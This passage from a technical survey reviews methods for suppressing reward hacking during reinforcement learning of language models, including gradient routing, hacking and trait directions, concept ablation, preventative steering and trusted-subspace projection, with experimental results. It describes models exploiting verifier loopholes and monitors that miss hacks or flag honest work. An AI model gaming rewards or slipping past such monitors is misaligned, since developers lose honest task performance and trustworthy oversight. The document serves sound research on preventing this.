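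How much GRAFT depends on anchor updates varies by task. On Countdown-Code, three runs without them had a solve rate of 77.8% and a hacking rate of 0.4%, not significantly different from GRAFT with anchors. In the toy environments, omitting anchors reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two cases and below the untrained model's level in a third. Ward and colleagues suspect that Countdown-Code would also require anchors with longer training.

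Good anchors may be hard to find for realistic tasks, because a developer who could guarantee that an environment had no loopholes might simply train on it. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, which are more practical to check for loopholes. A developer with several monitors could also use some for penalties and others for routing.

Nobody has yet tested GRAFT with a language model as the monitor. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots, and the supervised experiment used a random sample of known hacks. A language model monitor would make less predictable mistakes and would also flag honest responses. Under GRAFT, a correct solution flagged by mistake would update only the FORGET adapter, which developers later remove, so the model would lose whatever it had learned from that solution. The language model monitor in Wong and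 colleagues' LeetCode benchmark flagged many honest responses. With a monitor like that, the model could lose much of its progress on the task.

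## Finding a hacking direction and acting on it

GRAFT needs a monitor to determine which responses update which adapter. A hacking direction could do that sorting instead, or it could be applied to every update in the same way. A few dozen example pairs are enough to compute a direction, but it is hard to know what it measures, because a vector that separates some hacks from some honest solutions may reflect another difference between them.

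### Building the direction

The standard method resembles the one Wu and Tang used for their shortcut direction, but starts from pairs of solutions to the same problems, one honest and one that exploits a loophole. The model reads both, and the hacking direction $v$ is the average difference between its activations on the hack and on the honest solution. Subtracting largely cancels whatever the two solutions share, such as the topic of the problem, but $v$ also includes any other consistent difference between them, so it partly measures length if the hacks are shorter than the honest solutions.

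Real transcripts contain subtler differences of this kind. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B attempting programming tasks, some with deliberately wrong tests that only a hack could pass. They averaged the model's activations over sentences in which it was hacking and subtracted the average over the rest of its reasoning in the same attempt. They did the same for sentences in which it declined to hack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model stops reasoning and acts.

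Scaling both vectors to length 1 and subtracting one from the other removes what they share. For example, subtracting $(-0.6, 0.8)$ from $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(1.2, 0)$, so the shared second coordinate cancels. Meek and colleagues used their direction to monitor and steer a finished model, but they didn't test it in training.

The same recipe works with gradients. Replacing each activation vector with the solution's score vector gives

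$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(x_i, y_i^{\text{hack}}) - s(x_i, y_i^{\text{honest}})\big),$$

which has one coordinate for every trainable parameter. This version has an exact meaning. A score vector is the gradient of a log-probability, so $v$ is the gradient of the average log-odds of the hack against the honest solution. A small step perpendicular to $v$ leaves those average log-odds unchanged.

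### Removing the direction from the policy gradient

Projection replaces the policy gradient $g$ with $g - (u\cdot g)\,u$, where $u$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Under the growth condition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the log-ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the update with $s_H - s_G$. If $u$ pointed exactly along $s_H - s_G$, projection would therefore keep the ratio constant.

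In the earlier two-dimensional example, with $s_G = (1, 0)$, $s_H = (0.5, 1)$ and half of all accepted responses being hacks, the policy gradient is $(0.375, 0.25)$. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of hacks at a rate of 0.44 and that of correct answers at 0.375. Removing the component along $s_H - s_G = (-0.5, 1)$ leaves $(0.4, 0.2)$, and both then rise at 0.4. The share of accepted responses that are hacks stops growing, but the model still hacks more often than before because the verifier accepts more of its responses. Subtracting the component twice gives $(0.425, 0.15)$, so the log-probability of correct answers rises at 0.425 and that of hacks at 0.36.

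A direction built from a few dozen pairs only roughly estimates $s_H - s_G$, so how well this works has to be tested. Nobody appears to have published a reinforcement learning experiment that projects a hacking direction out of the policy gradient. The closest work is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which instead keeps the gradient inside a subspace learned from clean training. The evidence on removing an unwanted direction comes from supervised fine-tuning, where researchers have mostly used directions in activation space.

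Such a direction can still constrain the weights, because a layer's weight gradient is built from activations and their gradients. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$, and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to that output. The gradient for $W$ from one token is then the matrix $\delta x^\top$. With $\delta = (3, 2)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, it is

$$\delta x^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

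If the unwanted direction in the output is $(1, 0)$, removing it from $\delta$ sets the top row to zero. A plain gradient step then can't change $W$'s output along that direction for any given input. But earlier layers can still change the input, which can move the output along that direction.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Instead of editing only the gradient, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted directions from the activations during training. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted subspace, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) replaces each activation vector $h$ with

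$$h' = h - VV^\top h.$$

The chain rule then applies the same projection to the gradient $\nabla_{h'}L$ on its way back through the network:

$$\nabla_h L = (I - VV^\top)\,\nabla_{h'} L.$$

Ablating the subspace during training means the model can't use it at that point in the network, and no gradient flows through it there. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

CAFT doesn't require examples of the unwanted behaviour. One version fine-tunes a model normally, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which its activations differ most from the original model's. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A person then decides which directions or features are undesirable by looking at the texts on which each is most active.

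The main experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the ablated directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. Ablating PCA directions reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral Small 24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Among models that wrote the same amount of insecure code, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned than those trained on fewer examples, so learning less does not fully explain the effect. Directions chosen by a person worked better than random or top-ranked ones.

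Reward hacking is more like their other experiments, in which two rules fit the training data equally well, just as a hack and a correct solution both satisfy the verifier. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example the stereotypical gender of a profession pointed to the same answer. In the test examples, the stereotype pointed to the wrong answer. On this and similar tasks, ablation raised test accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases.

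CAFT failed when the two rules were hard to tell apart inside the model. In one task, the model had to answer a question about subject–verb agreement and ignore one about pronouns, or the reverse, and the researchers struggled to isolate features for these closely related concepts. A hack that uses most of the same features as honest programming could pose the same problem. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that the model may still use a concept through a route outside the ablated subspaces, and that ablating one bad solution may lead it to learn another.

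### Does the ablation or the blocked gradient do the work?

CAFT's developers later tested its effects on activations and gradients separately. One variant ablated the activations but let gradients flow as if there were no ablation. The other projected only the gradients. On one of their two models, ablating only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT. On the other, it did nothing, while projecting only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. They could not explain why the models differed.

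Ablating activations during training may sometimes help because it moves them towards the unwanted trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who developed persona vectors in 2025, noted that the original model's activations already had negative projections along the directions for evil behaviour and sycophancy. If a projection is normally −5, setting it to zero moves the activations 5 units towards the trait. Chen and colleagues suggested that CAFT worked in these cases because it acted like their own method, preventative steering, which deliberately moves activations towards the unwanted trait during training.

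### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds a trait vector $v$ to a layer's activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v.$$

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues build the vector. A model answers the same kinds of question, sometimes prompted to show the trait and sometimes prompted to show its opposite. A second model discards answers that don't fit. The vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

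Grant and colleagues found that the usual explanation is incomplete. It holds that the weights don't need to learn the trait because the vector already supplies it. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious answers, the vector at a strength of $\varepsilon = 2$ *raised* the model's initial error on that data from 3.70 to 3.97. A random vector of the same length raised it about as much, but only the evil vector prevented much of the trait from developing.

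They propose that the vector overshoots. Suppose fitting the data requires a projection of 3 along the evil direction, the model starts at 0, and steering adds 5. Training then pushes the model's own projection down towards −2, so removing the vector leaves the model less evil than it was at the start. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Without steering, the gradient pushed activations towards the evil direction, and with steering it pushed them away. After training, the steered model's own activations were lower along that direction than the original model's.

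The evil score was 91.7 out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with preventative steering. Steering with a random vector or a sycophancy vector had almost no effect, leaving 98% and 95% of the trait. Preventative steering also interfered with harmless learning. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, the ordinary model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, but the steered model wrote only 50.8% that way.

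Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without steering. For one epoch of training, they altered the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer and token.

| Component along the evil vector | Evil score after training |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to reduce the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to increase the trait | 96.1 |

Forcing the component along a random direction made almost no difference, so the evil direction matters. But removing it from the gradient barely slowed learning. Projecting out a single direction may therefore not be enough to suppress hacking, because the model can acquire the trait through other directions, and changes elsewhere in the network can still move its activations along the protected one. Forcing the sign worked much better, but continuing it beyond one epoch made the model incoherent.

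The gradient-only version of CAFT worked on one model, possibly because it used several directions found by examining what fine-tuning had changed, while Grant and colleagues used a single vector built from prompts. No experiment compares the two kinds of subspace on the same task.

A trait vector can also change behaviour it was not built to affect. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data containing invented facts while adding a hallucination vector. At the highest steering strength, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and by 39 and 85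 percentage points in the other two models. Yet the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three.

This side effect was welcome, partly because the fine-tuning data appear to have weakened refusals. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were usually smaller and went in both directions. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on the XSTest benchmark but was unchanged on HarmBench. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be noise, but tests of general knowledge would not have shown even the large ones.

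Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering and CAFT on nine supervised tasks that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. Preventative steering gave one of the better trade-offs among existing methods, while CAFT did worse on average. Results varied a lot between tasks, and the confidence intervals were wide.

Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model generates its own training data. Adding the vector while the model writes its responses may produce more hacks, but adding it only during the update means that the policy being updated differs from the one that wrote the responses. Preventative steering did worse than GRAFT in Ward and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiment, so its results on malicious answers may not carry over to hacks that a model discovers for itself.

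### Projection that protects general ability

Projection has had more success at the opposite task, protecting a model's existing abilities from an update. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at mathematics or following instructions, a decline known as the alignment tax. To limit this decline, projection removes the part of the safety gradient that would disturb general ability, without changing the safety reward or loss.

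Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this in reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, protects a layer's inputs rather than a direction in its output. If the columns of $K$ are the inputs that a weight matrix $W$ receives on general tasks, a change $\Delta$ to $W$ has no effect on those tasks when $\Delta K = 0$. NSPO works as follows:

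1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and record each layer's inputs $K$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$. Those with small eigenvalues are directions in which the inputs barely vary from zero.
3. Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 into the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
4. During safety training, replace the gradient $\nabla_W J$ with $\nabla_W J\,\hat U\hat U^\top$.

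In the two-by-two example above, protecting the input $(0, 1)$ sets the right-hand column of the gradient to zero. The update can still change the layer's outputs for other inputs. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so the method needs a cut-off, which makes the protection approximate. The guarantee also assumes plain gradient steps, and Adam's rescaling can break it.

Niu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, using rewards from a safety classifier. The first two rows of the table give the rate of harmful responses, where lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better.

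| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Qwen2.5-7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 13.4% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

GRPO without any constraint also made the models safer, but substantially reduced their general ability. Adding a KL penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO came close to achieving both safety and general ability. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 improved ability but reduced safety, because it left fewer directions open to the update.

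Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect directions in parameter space instead. They compute gradients of the model's loss on small sets of general data and turn them into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$. They then remove the components along these vectors from the training gradient $g$ and update along what remains, $g - UU^\top g$. To first order, this update leaves the loss on the general data unchanged. They tested the method, OGPSA, in supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses), but not in reinforcement learning.

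After both stages of safety training, OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures exaggerate the benefit because they average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, and scores on one of them are very low. Llama's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, was 1.90% at the start, 0.28% after ordinary safety training and 3.28% with OGPSA. That difference of 3 percentage points adds 15.8 points to the average gain, more than Llama's entire improvement of 13.2 points.

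The instruction-following results are better evidence. Llama scored 67.3% on the IFEval benchmark at the start, 43.3% after ordinary training and 57.7% with OGPSA. Qwen's scores were 64.3%, 51.9% and 64.0%. Llama's improvement over ordinary training came with a loss of safety, as it scored 45.8% on the WildChat safety test with OGPSA and 59.4% without it.

The protected subspace also became outdated during training. In DPO training, Qwen scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when the researchers recomputed the subspace every five steps, 1.50% when they computed it once, and 1.57% with no projection. A hacking direction in parameter space might also need to be recomputed. Activation directions may last longer, since the ones Wu and Tang extracted hardly changed during ordinary training.

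Projection that protects abilities may not suppress hacks. Safety training damages mathematical ability only as a side effect, so a subspace that covers most of that ability may protect it well enough. But a hack earns reward, so training keeps reinforcing any route to it that the projection leaves open. A subspace that covers most of those routes may therefore only delay the hack.

### Routing updates by a direction

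A direction can also sort responses for gradient routing. Responses that lie far along it update an adapter that developers later remove. In 2026, a researcher working with a single GPU tested whether a direction from about 20 synthetic pairs could replace the labels that routing normally needs. If it can, developers could guard against hacks without first observing a model hack.

The researcher argued that the direction could miss many hacks but would need to be precise, rarely flagging honest solutions. Absorption may handle hacks without labels, whereas the update from an honest solution flagged by mistake would go into the adapter that developers discard. This argument is plausible, but the earlier language model experiments on absorption varied only the share of missing labels and did not test false alarms.

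The researcher trained Qwen3-4B on a scaled-down version of Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, with about 32 responses per step. For the first 30 steps, he or she added about four ready-made hacks to every batch so that hacking would appear quickly. Routing seemed to work extremely well.

| Direction used for routing | Hacking after removal of the adapter |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 32.3% |
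| Hacks versus correct solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random | 9.4% |

The vampire direction was a placebo, built in the same way but from pairs unrelated to programming, so it should not have worked. It did because the added hacks came from another source, while the model had written all the honest solutions and failed attempts itself. The direction therefore only had to separate outside text from the model's own, which almost any meaningful direction could do. If correct solutions from the same source had also been added, that separation would no longer have been enough to identify the hacks.

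A random direction alone would not have exposed the problem so clearly. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, so it tends to detect everything poorly. The random direction in this experiment was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the other two, it lay outside the subspace that the adapter used. Outperforming a random direction shows that a direction detects something, whereas outperforming a placebo is evidence that it detects the intended concept. Grant and colleagues used a sycophancy vector for a similar purpose, and its failure to prevent evil behaviour makes their result more convincing.

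The researcher then removed the confound and measured how well different directions identified hacks among responses the model had written itself. The measure was the $F_{0.5}$ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to precision than to catching every hack:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged responses that are hacks, and $R$ is the share of hacks that the direction flags. If a detector flags 60% of hacks, but only about half of the responses it flags are hacks, it scores 0.52. Every direction made without labels scored lower than this.

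| Where the direction comes from | Placebo | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Fitted on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations between layers | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The best label-free score was 0.45, but the researcher had selected the best-performing type of pair, which tends to inflate the score. With weight gradients, the placebo beat the hand-written pairs. At the two adapter sites, a direction fitted on the true labels did worse than one made without them, which suggests overfitting or a noisy measurement. Full training runs confirmed that these directions were not precise enough for routing.

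This is consistent with Wu and Tang's finding that hacks score higher on average along a shortcut direction, because two groups can have clearly different averages and still overlap too much to sort individual responses reliably. The higher scores with true labels also fit Wong and colleagues' success with a probe trained on examples of the exact hack.

### Starting the adapters in different places

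The researcher next used the direction to set the adapters' starting weights and dropped the sorting. One half of a LoRA adapter started aligned with the hacking direction, and the other half with its opposite. The researcher hoped that hacks would mostly strengthen the half that already responded to them. Both halves trained on every response for 30 steps, and the researcher then reset the hacking half to its starting values.

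The model hacked on 52.9% of test responses with both halves active. After the reset, it hacked on 19.5%, a 63% reduction, and solved 17.2% of problems honestly. When the researcher swapped the signs, so that the half meant for honest solutions was removed instead, hacking still fell to 22%, and the model solved 15% of problems. The researcher took this as a sign that the direction had some effect, but the gap between 19.5% and 22% is too small to support much of a conclusion. Most of the reduction could have come from removing half of what the model had learned. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, deleting one of two adapters without any routing also left hacking at about 22%.

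Each evaluation used only 32 problems, with one response to each. At that size, a model that hacks 5% of the time would show no hacks in about one evaluation out of five. The zeros in the first experiment are therefore less conclusive than they look, and so is any ranking of methods a few points apart.

Another proposal, so far untested, is to split each gradient instead of sorting responses. The component inside a subspace associated with hacking would update a disposable adapter, and the rest would update the model. Developers would not need to judge individual responses, and they could check which training environments made the adapter grow. Unlike ordinary projection, this method would let the adapter learn the hack, so there would be less pressure to learn it outside the subspace. It would still depend on finding a subspace that captures hacking and little else.

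## Keeping updates inside a trusted subspace

Removing a hacking direction from the gradient still allows updates in every other direction, so the model may learn the hack another way. A stricter approach keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the few directions in which clean training, on data without the loophole, changed the weights. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Deng, Huang and colleagues, tests this approach. The approach needs some clean data, but no monitor or examples of hacks. It is based on evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning mainly along one direction in each weight matrix.

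### The leading direction of a weight change

Let $\Delta W$ be the change that training makes to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this change as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each piece reads the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. The largest singular value comes first. For example,

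$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 5\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading piece multiplies the first input coordinate by 10 and outputs the result along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The other piece multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and outputs the result along a perpendicular direction. Dropping the weaker piece leaves a rank-1 approximation of the change.

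Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, added only the leading rank-1 component of each weight matrix's change during training to the original model. Across models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance, a result they call rank-1 dominance. It also held outside mathematics. After training on a simple form of poker, a 4-billion-parameter model won 65% of its games, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

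The rest of the change can be large even when rank-1 dominance holds. In one set of measurements, the leading piece had only 19.3% of the full change's length. Cai and colleagues scaled this piece up to the full change's length, which at that ratio makes it about five times longer. Their result shows that the leading direction is enough for reasoning if the model moves far enough along it.

Cai and colleagues also report that this direction evolves almost linearly during training. Their regression of accuracy on the direction has an average $R^2$ of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regression has many more coordinates than checkpoints and would closely fit even random vectors. A better test is whether early checkpoints predict later performance. Using the first 40% of a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, they extrapolated to a model that averaged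 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% after full training. With GRPO, the extrapolated model scored 49.4% and the fully trained one 51.5%.

### How simple are the updates?

Other studies find similar regularity. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most weights move along nearly straight lines during reinforcement learning, while linear fits for supervised fine-tuning had a typical $R^2$ of only about 0.4. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) extrapolates training with a linear fit along one leading direction. But *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that linear forecasts miss changes later in training.

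Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that the weight changes have over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with rank-1 dominance. A change can have full rank and still owe most of its effect on reasoning to one direction, because rank counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small. The matrix in the example has full rank, even though its leading piece is twice as strong as the other.

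In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on the arithmetic game Countdown and, every ten steps, replaced the accumulated weight change with its leading component. The training reward was much lower than under ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. The discarded directions had apparently helped the model earn reward on the training problems without making it much better at the task, which Ye and colleagues call implicit reward overfitting. This isn't reward hacking as such, but it gives some reason to hope that restricting updates to a narrow subspace can preserve ability while removing other ways of raising the reward.

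The discarded directions had some value, though. Keeping only the leading piece of the change that training made to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score on a safety benchmark from 77.4% to 73.2%, and on the MMLU test of general knowledge from 74.3% to 71.2%. Some of this damage may come from enlarging the remaining piece. A test of mathematical accuracy alone could miss these losses.

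Long training may also need more than one direction. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on programming problems. In every run, one direction dominated the change to the output layer at first. That direction gradually became less dominant in healthy runs, but it stayed dominant in runs that gave extra weight to failed responses. Those runs learned quickly at first, but their rewards later declined and their answers became less varied. This is only a correlation, since the study varied the weights on responses, not the number of directions available. But it suggests that a constraint that is harmless early in training could become harmful later.

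### Drift in a hacking run

Deng and colleagues propose that hacking begins when training leaves its usual direction. To measure this, they take the SVD of the weight changes from the original model at steps 20 and 80, and compare the leading output directions $u_1$. Their similarity is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if the direction moves from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(1, 0)$, the similarity is 0.6.

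To compare subspaces of several directions, they use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other and averages the cosines of the pairs.

In a run without reward hacking, the similarity averaged about 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run with hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower. The gap between the runs was much larger in the least similar layers, a few of which fell below 0.1 in the hacking run. Comparing five directions instead of one gave the same pattern, with slightly lower similarity in both runs.

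An average similarity of 0.6 is still far from a complete change of direction, since two random directions would have a similarity close to zero. Some similarity is also expected, because the change at step 80 includes whatever remains of the change at step 20.

The comparison doesn't show that drift causes hacking. Plain reinforcement learning approached its maximum proxy reward within about 50 steps in these experiments, so the model probably learned the hack between the two checkpoints. Learning any new behaviour, even an honest one such as a better method of solving equations, could turn the leading direction. An honest run in which the task changes after step 20 would help test this. If the direction turned just as much, drift would indicate new learning in general, and preventing drift would hold back honest learning too.

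### Projecting onto the trusted directions

The method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), works as follows:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data.
2. Take the SVD of each weight matrix's change and put the first $K$ output directions into the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Give each direction the weight $\alpha_i = \sigma_i / (\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_K)$, and put these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$.
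4. During reinforcement learning, replace each matrix's gradient $G$ with
$$G' = U \Lambda U^\top G .$$

With $K = 1$, the only weight is 1, so this is an ordinary projection. Suppose the trusted direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u^\top G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

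Both columns of $G'$ now point along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so for any input, a plain gradient step can change the matrix's output only in that direction. With larger $K$, the weights add up to 1, so the method shrinks the gradient as well as projecting it. If the two singular values are 10 and 5, it keeps two thirds of the gradient along one trusted direction and one third along the other.

TDGA restricts what each layer writes but not what it responds to. In the example, the numbers 2 and 3 come from the reinforcement learning gradient, not from the clean training. An update could therefore train a layer to write along a trusted direction whenever its input contains something that gives away the answer, so the trusted directions rule out some ways of implementing a hack but don't prevent every hack.

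In the two-dimensional example of the growth condition, projection slows the rise in the probability of hacks but doesn't stop it. With $s_G = (1, 0)$, $s_H = (0.5, 1)$ and a hacked share of 0.5, the log-probability of hacks rose at a rate of 0.44 and that of correct answers at 0.375. If clean training moves the parameters along $s_G$, projecting the update onto that direction leaves $(0.375, 0)$. Correct answers still gain at 0.375, but hacks now gain at only 0.19, so the hacked share of accepted responses shrinks.

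If the hack's score vector were $(1.5, 1)$ instead, the projected gradient would be $(0.625, 0)$. Hacks would then gain at a rate of 0.94 and correct answers at 0.625. Projection onto a clean direction therefore favours correct answers only if that direction helps them more than it helps hacks. We can't check this with clean data, because they contain no hacks.

### Results on mathematics

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 math problems with checkable answers from the Big-Math dataset. They added a loophole to the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving the problem. The model wrote eight responses to each training problem, and every method used the same weak KL penalty. The researchers measured the true reward on held-out problems without the loophole.

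The table compares TDGA with plain reinforcement learning and with two methods that favour flat regions of the reward, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It shows the true reward after one and two passes through the training data, and at its highest point.

| Method | After one epoch | After two epochs | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.190 | 0.000 | 0.505 |
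| Gradient regularisation | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.440 | 0.000 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

After two epochs, the model trained without the trusted subspace had lost all measured ability to solve problems honestly, while every version of TDGA kept the true reward above 0.5. Gradient regularisation and SAM only slowed the collapse.

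The peaks are much closer together. SAM's peak was slightly higher than rank-1 TDGA's, so a developer who could measure the true reward and stop SAM at the right moment would have done about as well. TDGA's main advantage is that the model keeps its ability longer when the developer can't measure the true reward. The evidence that TDGA teaches the model more is weaker, especially since the table has no score for the model before reinforcement learning. If that model already scored close to 0.5, TDGA may have preserved its ability without adding much.

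Lowering the subspace's rank $K$ leaves less room for the hack but also less for legitimate learning. The rank-1 version did not reach the hacking regime within 400 steps, whereas ranks 5 and 10 reached it at about step 200. Peak true reward was 0.522 at rank 1, 0.530 at rank 5 and 0.541 at rank 10. These differences are small given that sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, with at most 1,498 held-out problems and one response to each. The paper has no error bars from repeated runs.

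The timing of the two-epoch scores also favours the higher ranks. If the stated batch size counts responses, as is usual in GRPO, each step covers 256 problems and two epochs take about 190 steps. Ranks 5 and 10 would then have been scored just before the end of the period in which they are reported to be free of hacking. Only rank 1 has evidence of resisting the hack for much longer, and that evidence ends at step 400.

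### Does supervised training find the right directions?

TDGA takes its directions from supervised training, but Cai and colleagues found rank-1 dominance only in reinforcement learning, not in supervised fine-tuning. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the leading component of a supervised change recovered only 2.5% of the fully trained model's accuracy, and keeping 90% of the directions recovered only 47%. So low a score as 2.5% suggests that enlarging one component of a very large change had damaged the model. Deng and colleagues use only a few supervised steps, so their changes are probably smaller and may be simpler. Still, the rank-1 finding that motivates their method doesn't establish that supervised directions are the right ones to trust.

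Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give another reason for doubt. They compared weight changes with the leading directions in the SVD of the pretrained matrix $W$ itself. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided the weights that contribute most to these directions, while supervised fine-tuning targeted them. When they restricted reinforcement learning to those weights, it learned worse than with any other selection they tried. They warn that methods designed for supervised training may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

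A trusted direction is a leading direction of the change $\Delta W$, not of $W$, so this doesn't directly contradict Deng and colleagues. But the two kinds of direction could overlap if the supervised warm-up mainly changes the principal directions of $W$.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the two kinds of training use the same subspace. It compares the ten leading output directions after supervised fine-tuning with those after an offline version of GRPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. The closest pair of directions was typically 18.5 degrees apart (cosine 0.95), and the furthest pair was 76 degrees apart (cosine 0.24). Supervised training may therefore find one direction that reinforcement learning also uses and several that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. That would make a rank-1 trusted subspace easier to justify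 than a rank-10 one. But the comparison covers only attention matrices, and ordinary GRPO generates new responses as it learns, so its updates could use different directions.

*GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) imposes almost the opposite constraint. It prevents updates from reading or writing along the eight leading directions of each pretrained matrix and leaves all the others open. The researchers aim to prevent instability and loss of general ability, and don't test reward hacking. Across two models and three kinds of task, their method beat the strongest alternative by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. It also beat an ordinary low-rank adapter of the same rank, so limiting the rank doesn't explain the gain.

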